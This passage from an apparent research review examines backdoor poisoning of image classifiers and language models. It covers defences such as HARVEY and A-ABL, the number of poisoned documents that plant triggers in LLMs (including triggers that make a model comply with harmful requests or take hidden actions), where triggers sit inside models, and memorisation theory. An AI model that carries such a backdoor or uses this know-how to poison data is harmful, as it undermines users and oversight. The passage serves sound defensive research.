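HARVEY removes backdoors even though it doesn't separate poisoned images from clean ones perfectly. In its CIFAR-10 tests, it found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images, but between 17% and 50% of the images it discarded were clean. In the worst case, WaNet on the smaller network, it discarded roughly 5,000 clean images along with almost all 5,000 poisoned ones. Clean accuracy fell by just over one point. Missing poisoned images is usually the worse mistake, since networks can lose many clean images with little harm.

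A-ABL, the method in Zhao and Wressnegger's 2024 paper, leaves many poisoned images in the training set. It uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify them. A network first trains normally on the poisoned data. A-ABL then changes each colour value in every training image by at most 2 units on a scale of 255 and discards the images whose predictions barely change. Finally, a new network trains on adversarial versions of the remaining images, with changes of up to 8 units.

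The first step removes almost all images with a strong trigger, such as a patch, because the network keeps predicting the target class despite the changes. It is almost ineffective against subtler triggers. Poisoned images made up 10% of the data at the start, and after the split they made up 10.04% of the remaining data for Blend and 11.52% for WaNet. Ordinary training on that data produced attack success rates of 99.95% and 98.60%. Adversarial training cut them to 2.59% and 3.31%, because changes of 8 units are enough to disrupt these faint triggers.

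The method needs both steps. Adversarial training on the full dataset left BadNets with a success rate of 100%, and the network may even treat a patch as an especially reliable feature. With the split alone, only about 130 images poisoned by the input-aware attack remained in the training data, but the attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time on an ordinary network trained on that data. With both steps, the average success rate over seven attacks was 3.00%.

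Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that clean and poisoned images need not be strictly separated. Their results support this, provided that later training can suppress the remaining triggers. Average clean accuracy fell to 82.90%, around ten points below that of ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, but the network also resists adversarial examples. A-ABL is weak evidence for the claim about speed, because it sorts images by how hard the network's predictions are to change, and it removes the subtler triggers without finding them.

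### Separate data or separate weights?

These defences test different parts of the dual-task view. HARVEY trains its final network without most of the poisoned images, so that network's low attack success rate shows that poisoned and clean images can be told apart. It doesn't show that a network stores the backdoor and the clean task separately, because the rate would be just as low if the two had shared every neuron in the reference network.

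ABL is more relevant to the weights because it trains one network on both tasks and then removes the backdoor from it. HARVEY's reference network does the reverse, keeping the backdoor while unlearning the clean task. These methods show that training can weaken either task much more than the other. This fits the idea that the two tasks use partly separate directions in weight space, though the directions need not be at right angles. The loss of clean accuracy after ABL, especially with clean-label attacks, suggests that the directions often overlap.

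A control is also missing. If 500 images are enough to unlearn a backdoor, a similar number might be enough to unlearn any group of images that look alike, such as red sports cars among the automobiles. An experimenter could run the same gradient ascent on such a group and measure the network's accuracy on the other automobiles. If the network unlearned the group without losing that accuracy, the ease of removing a backdoor would reflect how networks store any consistent pattern, and a planted trigger would be an extreme case of such a pattern.

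## Whether language models show the same pattern

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. A backdoor trigger is usually a phrase in the prompt, the text the model answers or continues. The planted behaviour is a kind of output rather than one label from a fixed list.

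*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. If a user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model corrects the mistake, but it agrees with the user if the question begins with that phrase.

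Language models are also trained differently from image classifiers. An image classifier may process the same 50,000 pictures 100 times. A language model's first and longest stage, pretraining, uses billions of tokens of mostly web text, and the model processes most of it only once. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison either stage, and later training can weaken a backdoor planted earlier. Since few documents repeat, researchers usually plot a backdoor's progress against the number of poisoned documents processed so far rather than epochs.

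### 250 documents among billions of tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

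Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The planted rule was to write gibberish after the trigger.

To test the models, Souly and colleagues had them continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

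With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned share of the data was tiny, and it was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
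| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The backdoor also started working at a similar point in each run, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, for example, every model has processed half of its poisoned documents, but the largest has processed far more clean text.

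Model size and clean data grow together in this table, so one could be compensating for the other. The extra runs at the two smallest sizes varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and their results were also similar.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. This time the trigger was three Latin-sounding words that switched the text from English to German. They varied how many samples in a batch were poisoned and how often a poisoned batch appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and hardly on the amount of clean text between them.

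The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when individual batches contained many of them. When batches were entirely poisoned, the attack worked well after four batches, or about 4,000 samples at 1,024 per batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive gradient steps that include some poisoned samples.

### The same result in fine-tuning

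Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, so that it complied when the request contained the trigger. For every poisoned example they added a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They fitted the results with the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86·n^(−0.86^β)

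where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same points, as they acknowledge, so this one is only a summary of the range they tested.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result with the German backdoor. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, making the learning rate 16 times lower raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

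Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a trigger trained without any harmful answers. They added a single trigger word to harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". They also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and the size of the whole dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

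For Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the share of triggered requests that got a "Sure" climbed to almost 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Dataset size and model size made little difference. After "Sure", the Llama models usually gave a harmful answer, although the training data contained none. The smaller model gave harmful answers about 80% of the time with the trigger and less than 15% of the time without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the same threshold but wrote "Sure" and stopped.

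The poisoned examples taught the model to say "Sure", which it did reliably across runs. The harmful answer came from the model's earlier training and varied much more. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, it took about 150 poisoned examples to teach "Sure", and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time. The tests still used harmful requests, so the model had to apply the rule to a kind of prompt that was no longer in the poisoned examples.

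### No universal number

These thresholds are constant across dataset sizes, but not across attacks. An older paper, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), planted a trigger in a model that classifies film reviews. About 7 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 41%, measured on the training data, and about 17 gave more than 95%. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to take a hidden extra action, which required far more poisoned examples. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. Fewer than 750 never worked, even when they made up 49% of the data, and the training loss did not predict success.

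| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* | Wrong label for a film review | Fine-tuning | Between 7 and 17 |
| Tan and colleagues | The answer "Sure" | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | A switch to German (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | Between 100 and 250 |
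| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden extra action | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 |

The studies used different models, learning rates and definitions of success, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the behaviour itself. The model family also matters. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a backdoor mostly failed at a poisoning rate of 1%. It worked by 2% in Llama and Mistral models, but Qwen and OLMo models didn't make a clear transition until 5%.

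The figure of 250 documents also comes from an easy case. Souly and colleagues used gibberish, which is simple to produce, and measured it before any later training could interfere. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in pretraining and tested for it after several clean stages of fine-tuning. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes they tried.

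### Why the count could matter more than the share

In the one-step calculation for logistic regression, the poisoning rate ρ sets how far the weights move towards the trigger. Adding up the steps over training removes much of the apparent conflict with the finding that the share of poisoned documents hardly matters. Halving ρ halves the average push per step. But if the dataset is also twice as large and the model goes through it once, training has twice as many steps, so the total push, which depends on the number of poisoned documents, stays the same.

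This argument from extra steps works only if the clean steps in between don't undo the push. As a rough calculation, suppose each poisoned document adds one unit to the response to the trigger, and that in the 13-billion-parameter model, the billion tokens of clean text before the next one erase 5% of the accumulated response. The response could then never exceed 20 units. In the smallest model the gaps are about 20 times shorter, so the same rate of erasure would leave about 185 units after 250 documents. The attack would therefore be far weaker in the large model, but the results don't show this. Either clean text erases very little, or large models learn much more from each poisoned document.

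Direct evidence shows that training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the attack success rate fell slowly over more than a thousand steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though every mixture had first reached nearly 100%. In Llama fine-tuning, enough clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster still. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. So clean text interferes only weakly with a backdoor while poisoned documents keep renewing it, but can nearly erase it once they stop.

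The order of the examples also matters in a way that nobody has explained well. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, Llama needed more of them to learn the trigger after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models learn more from each poisoned document. Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. With the most effective trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. But they tested the models after fine-tuning, and larger models may just be better at keeping a backdoor through it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor,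 while a 7-billion-parameter model needed at most 15. But *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found no steady trend. One backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the output, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

Souly and colleagues' results can also be explained without assuming that larger models learn more efficiently, because the backdoor still worked in the smaller models when the amount of clean text changed fourfold and model size stayed the same.

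The choice of optimiser may also contribute. Language models usually train with Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A parameter that rarely gets a gradient, such as one tied to a rare trigger word, can therefore take a large step when one arrives, even if the poisoned document is a small part of the batch. This could plausibly make the share of poisoned data matter less than it does in plain gradient descent, but Souly and colleagues did not test it.

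### When clean data helps the backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor depends on clean data, which the work above treats as neutral or harmful to it. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on only these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. A copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

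Extra training steps don't explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. The effect also appeared outside language models. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". After training, the network classified only 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding correctly labelled images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

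They explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task (continuing a list of numbers) always occur together, so either could account for the planted trait. The penalty on large weights favours the task because it is the bigger feature. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves only the trigger. The strength of the backdoor is

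L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly the penalty resists crediting the task and the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, and no further amount can raise it above 0.77.

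This is another reason the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. With plenty of clean data for contrast, the last term vanishes and L depends only on n_p. Pretraining always provides plenty of contrast, because poisoned documents begin like any other.

The formula doesn't account for the way dilution can weaken a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that more clean data weakened the backdoor again when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The poisoned examples in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs were far more diluted, but the backdoors still worked, perhaps because a page of gibberish is a much stronger signal than a list of numbers with no visible German.

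### Do language models learn the trigger first?

Early experiments on text classifiers gave opposite results. In 2022, *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* reported that a pretrained model learns the main task first and the trigger only later, when it starts to overfit. The paper's defences therefore limit the model's capacity, the number of epochs or the learning rate. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in their frequency experiments with BERT. They also cite a 2023 study by Gu (not the Gu who co-wrote *BadNets*) in which the loss fell faster for the backdoor than for the main task.

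A pretrained model already has most of what it needs to tell a good review from a bad one, so fine-tuning may finish the clean task within a few steps. The trigger phrase, however, means nothing to the model before fine-tuning. Whether the model learns the clean task or the trigger first could then depend on the poisoning rate and on how much of the clean task pretraining has already covered, which may explain why the findings differ.

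Success rates measured during fine-tuning show that models can learn a backdoor quickly, but not that they learn it before the clean task. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, using a trigger made of a phrase and an image patch in about 1% of the data. After one epoch, the attack worked almost every time for nearly all the planted behaviours. The phrase alone worked about as well, while the patch alone still did almost nothing after five epochs. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern if the model learned the phrase first.

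For pretraining, comparing the loss on clean and poisoned documents can be misleading. No model can predict random tokens, so the loss on Souly and colleagues' gibberish stays high even when the model has learned perfectly to produce gibberish after the trigger. The model's behaviour is a better guide, and it suggests that the trigger isn't learned first. Their runs with 100 poisoned documents failed. If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, a run with 250 can't succeed until the model has seen more than 100, about 40% of the way through training. By then the 13-billion-parameter model has processed about 104 billion tokens and can write fluent text. The model needs few examples to learn the trigger, but it sees them so rarely that it learns most of the language first.

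### Where the trigger sits in the model

Other recent studies look inside trained models, so they show where a backdoor operates but not when the model learned it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced language-switching triggers in models of up to 24 billion parameters. The trigger signal mostly formed in the earliest layers, within the first four to seven even in the largest model.

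In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether a prompt contained the trigger. The classifiers were at least 90% accurate from the first layer on. That alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a fixed phrase changes the activations of any model, poisoned or not. The stronger evidence is that disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut the attack success rate by around 90%.

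A language model's backdoor can be separate from its main task in some layers and share a mechanism with it in others. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a trigger during pretraining, a harmless Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. Through the middle and late layers, classifiers trained to recognise the language from the activations still identified the text as English. The trigger's signal was orthogonal to the model's usual signal for language, measured in the activations rather than in the parameter gradients that define orthogonality for image classifiers. The final layer then turned both signals into French in the same way, so the backdoor reused the mechanism the model already had for writing French.

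## Whether learning a trigger is memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorisation" for at least three things. One is fitting a false label, as when a network classifies a frog image stamped with a trigger as an airplane because it is labelled that way in the training data. Another is storing a single example, so that the network's output for a photograph depends on that photograph having been in the training set. The third is learning a rule that holds in the training set but not outside it, such as "a grid in the corner means airplane".

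A network that fits its poisoned data has by definition fitted false labels. If the attack works on new images, the network has also learned a false rule. It is less obvious whether the network stores the poisoned examples one by one.

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, call storing single examples "example-level memorisation" and learning shortcuts "heuristic memorisation". *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also lists exact memorisation, in which a language model reproduces its training text. A backdoor doesn't require exact memorisation, since a model can write gibberish after a trigger without repeating any from the poisoned documents.

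### Leaving out one example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave single-example memorisation a formal definition:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ∼ A(S)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ∼ A(S∖i)]

Here S is the training set, S∖i is the same set without example i, and A is the training procedure. A produces a trained network h, which varies from run to run because the starting weights and batches are random. The score is the probability that h gives input xᵢ its recorded label yᵢ after training on S, minus the same probability after training on S∖i. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

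The definition implies that a poisoned image's memorisation score depends on how common the trigger is in the training data. This is an inference, not a measurement. Suppose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images carry the grid and the label "airplane", and one of them is a frog. A network retrained without the frog still learns from the other 4,999 images to associate the grid with "airplane". It almost certainly gives the frog that label anyway, so the frog's score is near 0. But if the frog is the only poisoned image, a network trained without it doesn't learn that association and is unlikely to label it "airplane". A network that trains on the frog and fits all its data does give it that label, so the score is near 1.

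The attack success rate can be used to roughly estimate the scores in between. Feldman shows that the expected average score over a dataset equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. By the same argument, if the attacker picks images at random, the average score of the poisoned examples should be about their training accuracy minus the attack success rate. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.52% for BadNets with 500 poisoned images, so the average score was probably at most about 0.005. In Li and Liu's smallest MNIST experiment, 200 poisoned images gave a success rate of 69%. If the network fitted all 200, their average score was about 0.31, which would mean that the network relied partly on storing individual examples. The estimate fails for clean-label attacks because the stamped training images show airplanes, unlike the stamped test images.

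A score near 0 doesn't prove that the network learned a general rule. If the attacker added 5,000 copies of one stamped frog, removing a single copy would change nothing, even if the network recognised only that frog. In the ordinary attack, the success rate on new images rules out the possibility that the network recognises only the images it was trained on. Each poisoned example in that attack is replaceable, but removing all 5,000 would remove the backdoor.

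The earlier linear model, which can fit poisoned examples through a trigger weight or by memorising each image's noise pattern, shows how the score could change with the number of examples. As before, a is the trigger strength and σ² is the squared length of a noise pattern. If training includes m other poisoned examples but leaves this one out, its output is

−1 + 2q/(1 + q), where q = m·a²/σ²

Training on the example as well raises its output to 1, a change of 2/(1 + q). With σ² = 100 and a = 1, the results are:

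| Other poisoned examples | Output when training leaves the example out | Change when training includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The output changes gradually, but Feldman's score depends only on the output's sign, which gives the predicted label. In this model the score is 1 with fewer than 100 other poisoned examples and 0 with more than 100. The threshold of 100 depends on the chosen numbers, and a stronger trigger lowers it.

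### When the trigger is rare

Feldman's theory also explains why storing a lone example can be useful. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare, such as birds photographed from an unusual angle. If the training set has only one example from a subpopulation, the network may be unable to infer its label from the rest of the data. Storing that label then improves predictions for similar images. But if a mislabelled example comes from a subpopulation with many correctly labelled examples, the network can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one may make its predictions worse.

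Stamped images behave like a subpopulation of their own. When the training set contains 5,000 of them labelled "airplane", the others support each one's label, even though most of the images don't show airplanes. When it contains only one, the network has to store the label, but what it stores may still carry over to other stamped images. An example can therefore have a high memorisation score even when the network learns a general rule from it. The proof by Peinemann and colleagues that one poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor is an extreme case of this.

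Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples ordinary networks need to learn a spurious pattern. They added a fixed pattern to some training images of one class, without changing the labels, and counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the probability of that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest random-noise pattern, this count rose significantly when only three of the 50,000 or more training images had the pattern. This held for both target classes they tried on each of three datasets. A rise of 0.1 often leaves the predicted label unchanged, and accuracy on test images with the pattern dropped further only once about 10 to 100 training images had it.

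Yang and colleagues also tried to infer from a network's outputs whether a particular image had been in its training set. This was generally easier for patterned images when there were few of them. The method works only if a network responds differently to training images and new ones, so the result fits the idea that networks store rare patterned examples more individually. But the experiment used correct labels, so it doesn't show how networks store false labels.

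### Measurements of influence

Feldman's score measures how much training on an example affects the model's prediction for that same example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) contrasts this with cross-influence, the effect of training on one example on predictions for others. Two studies estimated cross-influence on poisoned data.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) describes an experiment in which 100 MNIST images of the digit 0 were given a trigger and the label "1". For 100 test images with the trigger, all the methods for estimating influence gave the poisoned training images higher scores than the clean ones. On a second dataset, CoMNIST, only three of the methods did. Cinà and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training data and identified the seven training images that most influenced one randomly chosen test image. In flexible classifiers,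 many of the seven contained the trigger, while simpler classifiers relied less on images with the trigger.

These results suggest that classifiers use what they learn from some stamped images when they classify others. The results don't show how much the prediction for a stamped training image depends on that image.

*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a practical way to measure this, using false labels without a trigger. The experimenters corrupted 10% of the labels and trained a modest number of networks on different subsets of the data. For each mislabelled example, they compared the outputs of networks that had trained on it with those of networks that had not. The differences were consistently large in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, and varied more in networks without it. Repeating the procedure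 with 10% poisoned images would directly test the inference from Feldman's definition. If the inference is correct, the differences should be close to zero, even though the same share of labels is altered.

### Random labels and shared patterns

Networks also learn triggers and random labels at different speeds. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues defined memorisation as how networks behave when trained on noise. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts. When trained on real data, the networks consistently got some examples right and others wrong, but the examples differed much less in difficulty when the data was noise. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. Some methods for reducing overfitting also made noise harder to fit without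 worsening results on real data.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured the difference more precisely with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs the network needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images was close to

a + b/n

where a and b are fitted constants. For true labels a was 10.3, for random labels it was 34.7, and b was about 75,000 for both. On all 50,000 images, this comes to about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones.

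In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, six of nine attacks had a poisoned loss of almost zero after two epochs. The networks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but common triggers clearly behave more like simple patterns than like random labels. The difference Arpit and colleagues found is between shared patterns and noise, so it doesn't matter that the poisoned labels are false.

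The formula also implies that random labels take fewer epochs to memorise when the dataset is larger. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite. Attri and Guth infer from their result that networks don't learn even arbitrary labels independently of one another. Multiplying the formula by n gives a·n + b, the total number of times the network processes an image. A simpler explanation may be that b is a fixed amount of start-up training, which takes fewer epochs when each epoch contains more images. That would also explain why b is nearly the same for true and random labels.

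Attri and Guth then compared 20 networks trained on the same random labels from different starting weights. The networks agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones, and the disagreement grew as they became more confident. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, had similarly concluded that networks have one way to learn and many ways to memorise. Successfully backdoored networks, by contrast, have to agree on almost all new stamped images, because if two of them each give the target class to 99% of these images, they agree on at least 98%.

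Networks that learn a shortcut also differ internally from networks that memorise examples. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks on digits whose colour matched the label and others on data with shuffled labels. In networks that relied on colour, each neuron's activation varied less from image to image, and different neurons carried more of the same information. Networks that memorised individual examples had more varied activations. The tight cluster that Liu and colleagues found for the blended attack looks more like a learned shortcut, because it holds almost no information that distinguishes one poisoned image from another.

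*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes how a language model stored single examples when it learned addition from data with some wrong labels. Before the model memorised the wrong labels, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards, the neuron kept largely the same pattern but was suppressed for one memorised problem. The model stored that problem as a local exception to a general pattern, whereas a trigger that works on any image requires a broad change in the network's behaviour.

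### Changing the trigger after training

Most backdoor experiments use exactly the same trigger in training and testing. Wu and colleagues instead trained networks on one version of a trigger and tested them on others. They placed the BadNets patch in the middle of the image or in one of the four corners, blended the overlay at five weights from 0.01 to 0.4, and used stripes of five strengths.

Above a threshold strength, stronger overlays and stripes were more likely to activate the backdoor at test time. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the threshold for the overlay was a weight of about 0.05. Networks generally responded to a wider range of triggers when more of the training data was poisoned.

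When a network could learn a weak trigger at all, training on it produced a backdoor that generalised better to other trigger strengths. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also say that training on a very strong trigger can keep a network from responding to weaker ones. This agrees with Flynn and colleagues' theory.

Moving the patch caused clearer failures. For example, a CIFAR-10 backdoor worked with the patch in either top corner but not in either bottom corner. The farther the patch was from its training position, the less it activated the neurons associated with the backdoor.

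All the test photographs were new to the network, and it still gave them the target class when the patch was in a suitable place, so these failures are not evidence that it stored single examples. Its rule included the patch's position and was therefore narrower than "this patch means airplane".

### From one example to another

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, derived a formula for how the effect of one training example carries over to another input. In their setting, an input z has a core feature x, which determines the label, and a spurious feature y, such as the background. The model is linear in a fixed set of features φ(z), and has enough of them to fit every training label. Let f be the model trained on all the data and f₋₁ the model trained without example z₁. For any input z,

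f(z) − f₋₁(z) = F(z, z₁)·[f(z₁) − f₋₁(z₁)]

The part in brackets is the model's sensitivity to z₁, which is like Feldman's score but uses outputs instead of probabilities. The other factor is the feature alignment,

F(z, z₁) = φ(z)ᵀPφ(z₁) / |Pφ(z₁)|²

where P removes everything in a feature vector that the other training examples already cover. The alignment is 1 if z is the same as z₁, and 0 if z shares nothing with the part of z₁ that is new to the model.

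The formula holds because both models fit all the other training examples exactly. The difference between their weights can't change the outputs on those examples, so it must lie along Pφ(z₁), the new part of z₁. The output for any input therefore changes in proportion to that input's overlap with this direction.

Bombari and Mondelli test for memorisation by combining the spurious feature of a training example with a new core feature. If the model's output still varies with the original example's label g, the model has memorised a link between the two. They show that the covariance between the output and g is at most

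γ·√R·√Var(g)

where R is the model's average squared error on new data and γ is the typical alignment between the original example and the new combination.

Their main theorems cover two simplified versions of a two-layer network, one with a fixed, random first layer and the other a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights. In both, the alignment is almost the same for every training example. It stays above zero as long as the activation function is non-linear and the spurious feature makes up a fixed share of the input. Such models therefore memorise spurious features to some extent unless their error on new data vanishes, and they memorise less as that error falls.

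The activation function has a large effect on γ. If α is the share of the input that the spurious feature takes up, γ is α² for one tested function and α⁸ for another. When α is 0.5, γ is 0.25 for the first and about 0.004 for the second.

In experiments, researchers trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images surrounded by a border of random noise, then showed them only the border. Networks trained on more images were more accurate on ordinary test images and less able to give the original label from the border alone. The result also held for convolutional networks and ResNets.

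These theorems do not cover backdoors, because they assume that the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. Each noise border appears on only one image, whereas a trigger appears on many images, always with the same label. But the formula for the effect of one example does not require the feature to be unrelated to the label, so it applies to poisoned data in the same kind of model.

In the linear model from the table, a single poisoned example adds two new things, its own noise pattern and the trigger. A new stamped image shares only the trigger, so the alignment is

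F = a²/(a² + σ²)

The sensitivity to the single poisoned example is 2 at every trigger strength. With σ² = 100 and a = 1, the output for a new stamped image rises by only 0.02, and the attack fails. With a = 20, it rises by 1.6, from −1 to 0.6, and the attack works. The model memorises the poisoned example equally well in both cases, but only the stronger trigger produces a rule that works on other images.

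The 2025 paper by Bombari and Mondelli doesn't cover triggers either. Its spurious feature tends to appear alongside the core feature. With more examples than weights and no penalty on large weights, their linear model on average learns no link between the spurious feature and the label. The same model would learn a trigger, because the label in poisoned data does depend on the trigger.

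## What triggers show about natural shortcuts

Planted triggers can teach us about natural shortcuts only if networks treat the two alike. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the distinction between triggers and shortcuts is largely artificial. They say that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a feature that was already there.

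### Hats and tennis balls

Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Statisticians in that field usually assume something about the clean data, for example that they are roughly Gaussian, and look for points that don't fit. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. So a defender who finds 500 images with the same pattern and label can't tell from the data alone whether an attacker put the pattern there.

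Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then shifted the trained network's prediction towards "cat". Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so a dataset could contain them without an attacker having added them.

Their other example needs no change to the dataset. Adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball". A tennis ball is good evidence for that label, so the argument applies to legitimate features as well as shortcuts.

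Every defence therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack. The assumption may be that poisoned images form their own cluster inside the network, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can make that last assumption false. Loss-based isolation relies on networks fitting poisoned images faster than clean ones.

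### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no function of the input, such as "contains cat ears". A feature's support is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes.

To define strength, they imagine training many networks on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output for an example with the feature when the subset contains k other examples with that feature but not the example itself. The output here is the margin in favour of the recorded label. The strength of the feature at k is

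s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more supporting example helps.

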